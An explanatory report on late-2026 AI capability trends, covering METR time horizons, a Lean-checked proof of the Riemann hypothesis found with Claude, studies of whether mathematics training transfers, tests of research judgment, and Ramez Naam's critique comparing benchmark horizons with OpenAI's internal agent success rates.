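The three measures that sped up in Epoch's results are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately pushed for progress. Epoch warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

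The acceleration could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown because reinforcement learning was taking a growing share of computing power. While that share is small, a developer can increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning tenfold without greatly increasing the total budget. Once the share is large, that computing power can grow only about as fast as the budget. The forecast slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

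### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

By then, models were scoring near the maximum on the hardest mathematics benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's research-level Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Like the five prompts in the image bet, Tier 4 can no longer help forecast progress in agents.

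On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), it was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

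Writing a 17-million-line proof takes a huge number of dependent steps, so unlike answering a contest question, it is a long task for an agent. The checker makes such a long task possible. Without a checker, an agent that gets each step right half the time has an even chance of completing just one step. If a checker rejects every wrong attempt and the agent can try each step 20 times, the agent fails at a step about once in a million, assuming the attempts are independent. It then has an even chance of completing more than 700,000 steps.

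Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer, so somebody still has to choose a promising approach. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding that choice until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore excellent evidence that AI can carry out very long work when a computer can catch its errors, but much weaker evidence about projects in which mistakes go unnoticed for weeks.

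### Whether mathematics training carries over

Researchers have trained a model on mathematics alone and tested it on other tasks. This is part of the experiment that would show whether progress in different areas comes from a shared ability or from separate efforts.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not gained much in other areas. Since those models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate written solutions, while others learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct answer.

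The copies trained by reinforcement learning also got better at other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost some of their general abilities. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and changes it less, whereas imitation trains it to write like someone else. The researchers found that imitation changed both the model's internal workings and its choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

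This may explain why the open models had gained so little elsewhere, since many developers had trained theirs by imitation. It also suggests that gains in mathematics have become better evidence about other abilities now that the leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the study's closest test to an agent task was a set of questions about planning, such as whether an action is possible in a described situation, which a model can answer without carrying out a plan.

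In another experiment, reported in *rStar2-Agent* (2025), Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, letting it write and run Python code as it worked. Its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from about 42% to 61% without any training on science. Its score on a test of calling software functions stayed roughly the same. Training on mathematics apparently improved its reasoning in another subject but did little for its use of unfamiliar tools, even though it had used Python throughout.

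Both experiments used Qwen models, which may respond unusually well to this kind of training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other companies' models gained little or nothing from random rewards. So training may improve Qwen models partly by bringing out habits they already had. Neither experiment tested tasks that take people hours, so it is still unknown whether mathematics training lengthens an agent's time horizon.

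### Work that needs judgment

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused much of the recent progress, agents should be weakest on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues added several such tasks for their November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

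In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both skills matter for automating AI research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth asking before an agent can run the experiments.

Judgment may still have improved. Newsroom America also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The summary doesn't explain what the bar was, and it's unclear how a design could be above it if METR found none useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment to compare with the one for software.

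In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured a narrower kind of judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, asked ten experienced researchers to score them, and tested whether models could guess which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so their preferences were almost worthless as labels. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers discussed their disagreements and only the judgments they felt strongly about were kept. Further filtering left 92 pairs, on which other experts would have agreed with the label about 77% of the time.

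The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. None of the others did clearly better than guessing. Even Fable 5's result could be luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which is a little harder to explain by chance.

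Some of the models' mistakes were fairly basic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. This bias may come from training that rewards following prompts exactly.

The models in this comparison came out between October 2025 and August 2026, when agents became far better at long software tasks. *TASTE* shows no comparable improvement, but with so few pairs, a rise of five or ten points could have gone undetected.

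Better tests will be hard to build. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that a scalable test of such work has to rely on an imperfect measure, such as another language model's opinion, so most people rely on their own experience of using the models. Chandwani and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Binary Correctness*, propose scoring long office tasks with detailed criteria written by experts, which also cover the quality of intermediate work. But once a score is reliable enough to measure progress, the work is no longer so hard to check, and developers can also use the score as a reward.

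### OpenAI's agents on everyday research

Companies that use agents internally can measure them on real work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

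A second report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave less favorable figures in November. Agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure was 23% in March. Agents can evidently finish some tasks lasting days and still fail at about half of those lasting an afternoon, because much of what researchers ask for is not "well-defined".

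The type of work mattered even more than the eight months of progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. That gap corresponds to a 16-fold difference in task length on the slope METR used to compare domains.

Sorting tasks by how easy they are to check would not have predicted this. Inference code is fairly easy to check, since tests can show whether it produces the right output quickly enough, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgment. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* offers two other explanations for uneven results within software: models do better when a task resembles their training data, and when they can reach a solution through many small, measurable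 improvements. A company's private inference code is probably unlike most of the code a model has seen.

### Naam's factor of 33

The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these undermine the best-known AI forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks imply for the same models. The benchmark figure is 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark figure is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

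Naam blames the selection of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can score as success or failure, which leaves out much of what makes ordinary work messy. Nathan Witkin had already argued in Transformer that METR's benchmark was not designed well enough for its role in forecasting. Naam credits METR with adding more open-ended tasks.

Naam's post lists three objections from other people, one of which is that he chose the wrong index. He estimated horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using ones METR had measured. METR's own figure for November is 27 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons have usually been about five times shorter, so its 80% horizon would be around five and a half hours. Dividing that by OpenAI's 12 minutes lowers the largest ratio from 133 to about 27, which is still close to Naam's figure of 33.

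Measuring the horizon at 80% success also makes the gap look bigger. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to length.

Another objection is that some of those tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data it can't access. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, the 94% horizon is about five times shorter than the 80% horizon, so this alone would reduce Naam's figure of 33 to about 7. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80%. Researchers could find out how many are impossible by having people attempt a sample of them.

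The two sets of human times may not be comparable either. METR times newcomers, who can be many times slower than people who already know the code. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would need, that difference could explain much of the gap. Naam's conclusion would still matter to an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's work an agent can do, but it would be weaker evidence that METR had measured agents badly.

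Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than those on benchmarks, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. But the rise from 23% to 46% since March implies that OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled every three to four and a half months, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. That is about as fast as METR's. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in both figures.

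The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. OpenAI's and Google's figures are similar, which makes a large difference between companies less likely, but neither set covers Anthropic's agents. METR examined those agents in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could answer the objection by publishing its agents' success rates by task length, as OpenAI has done.
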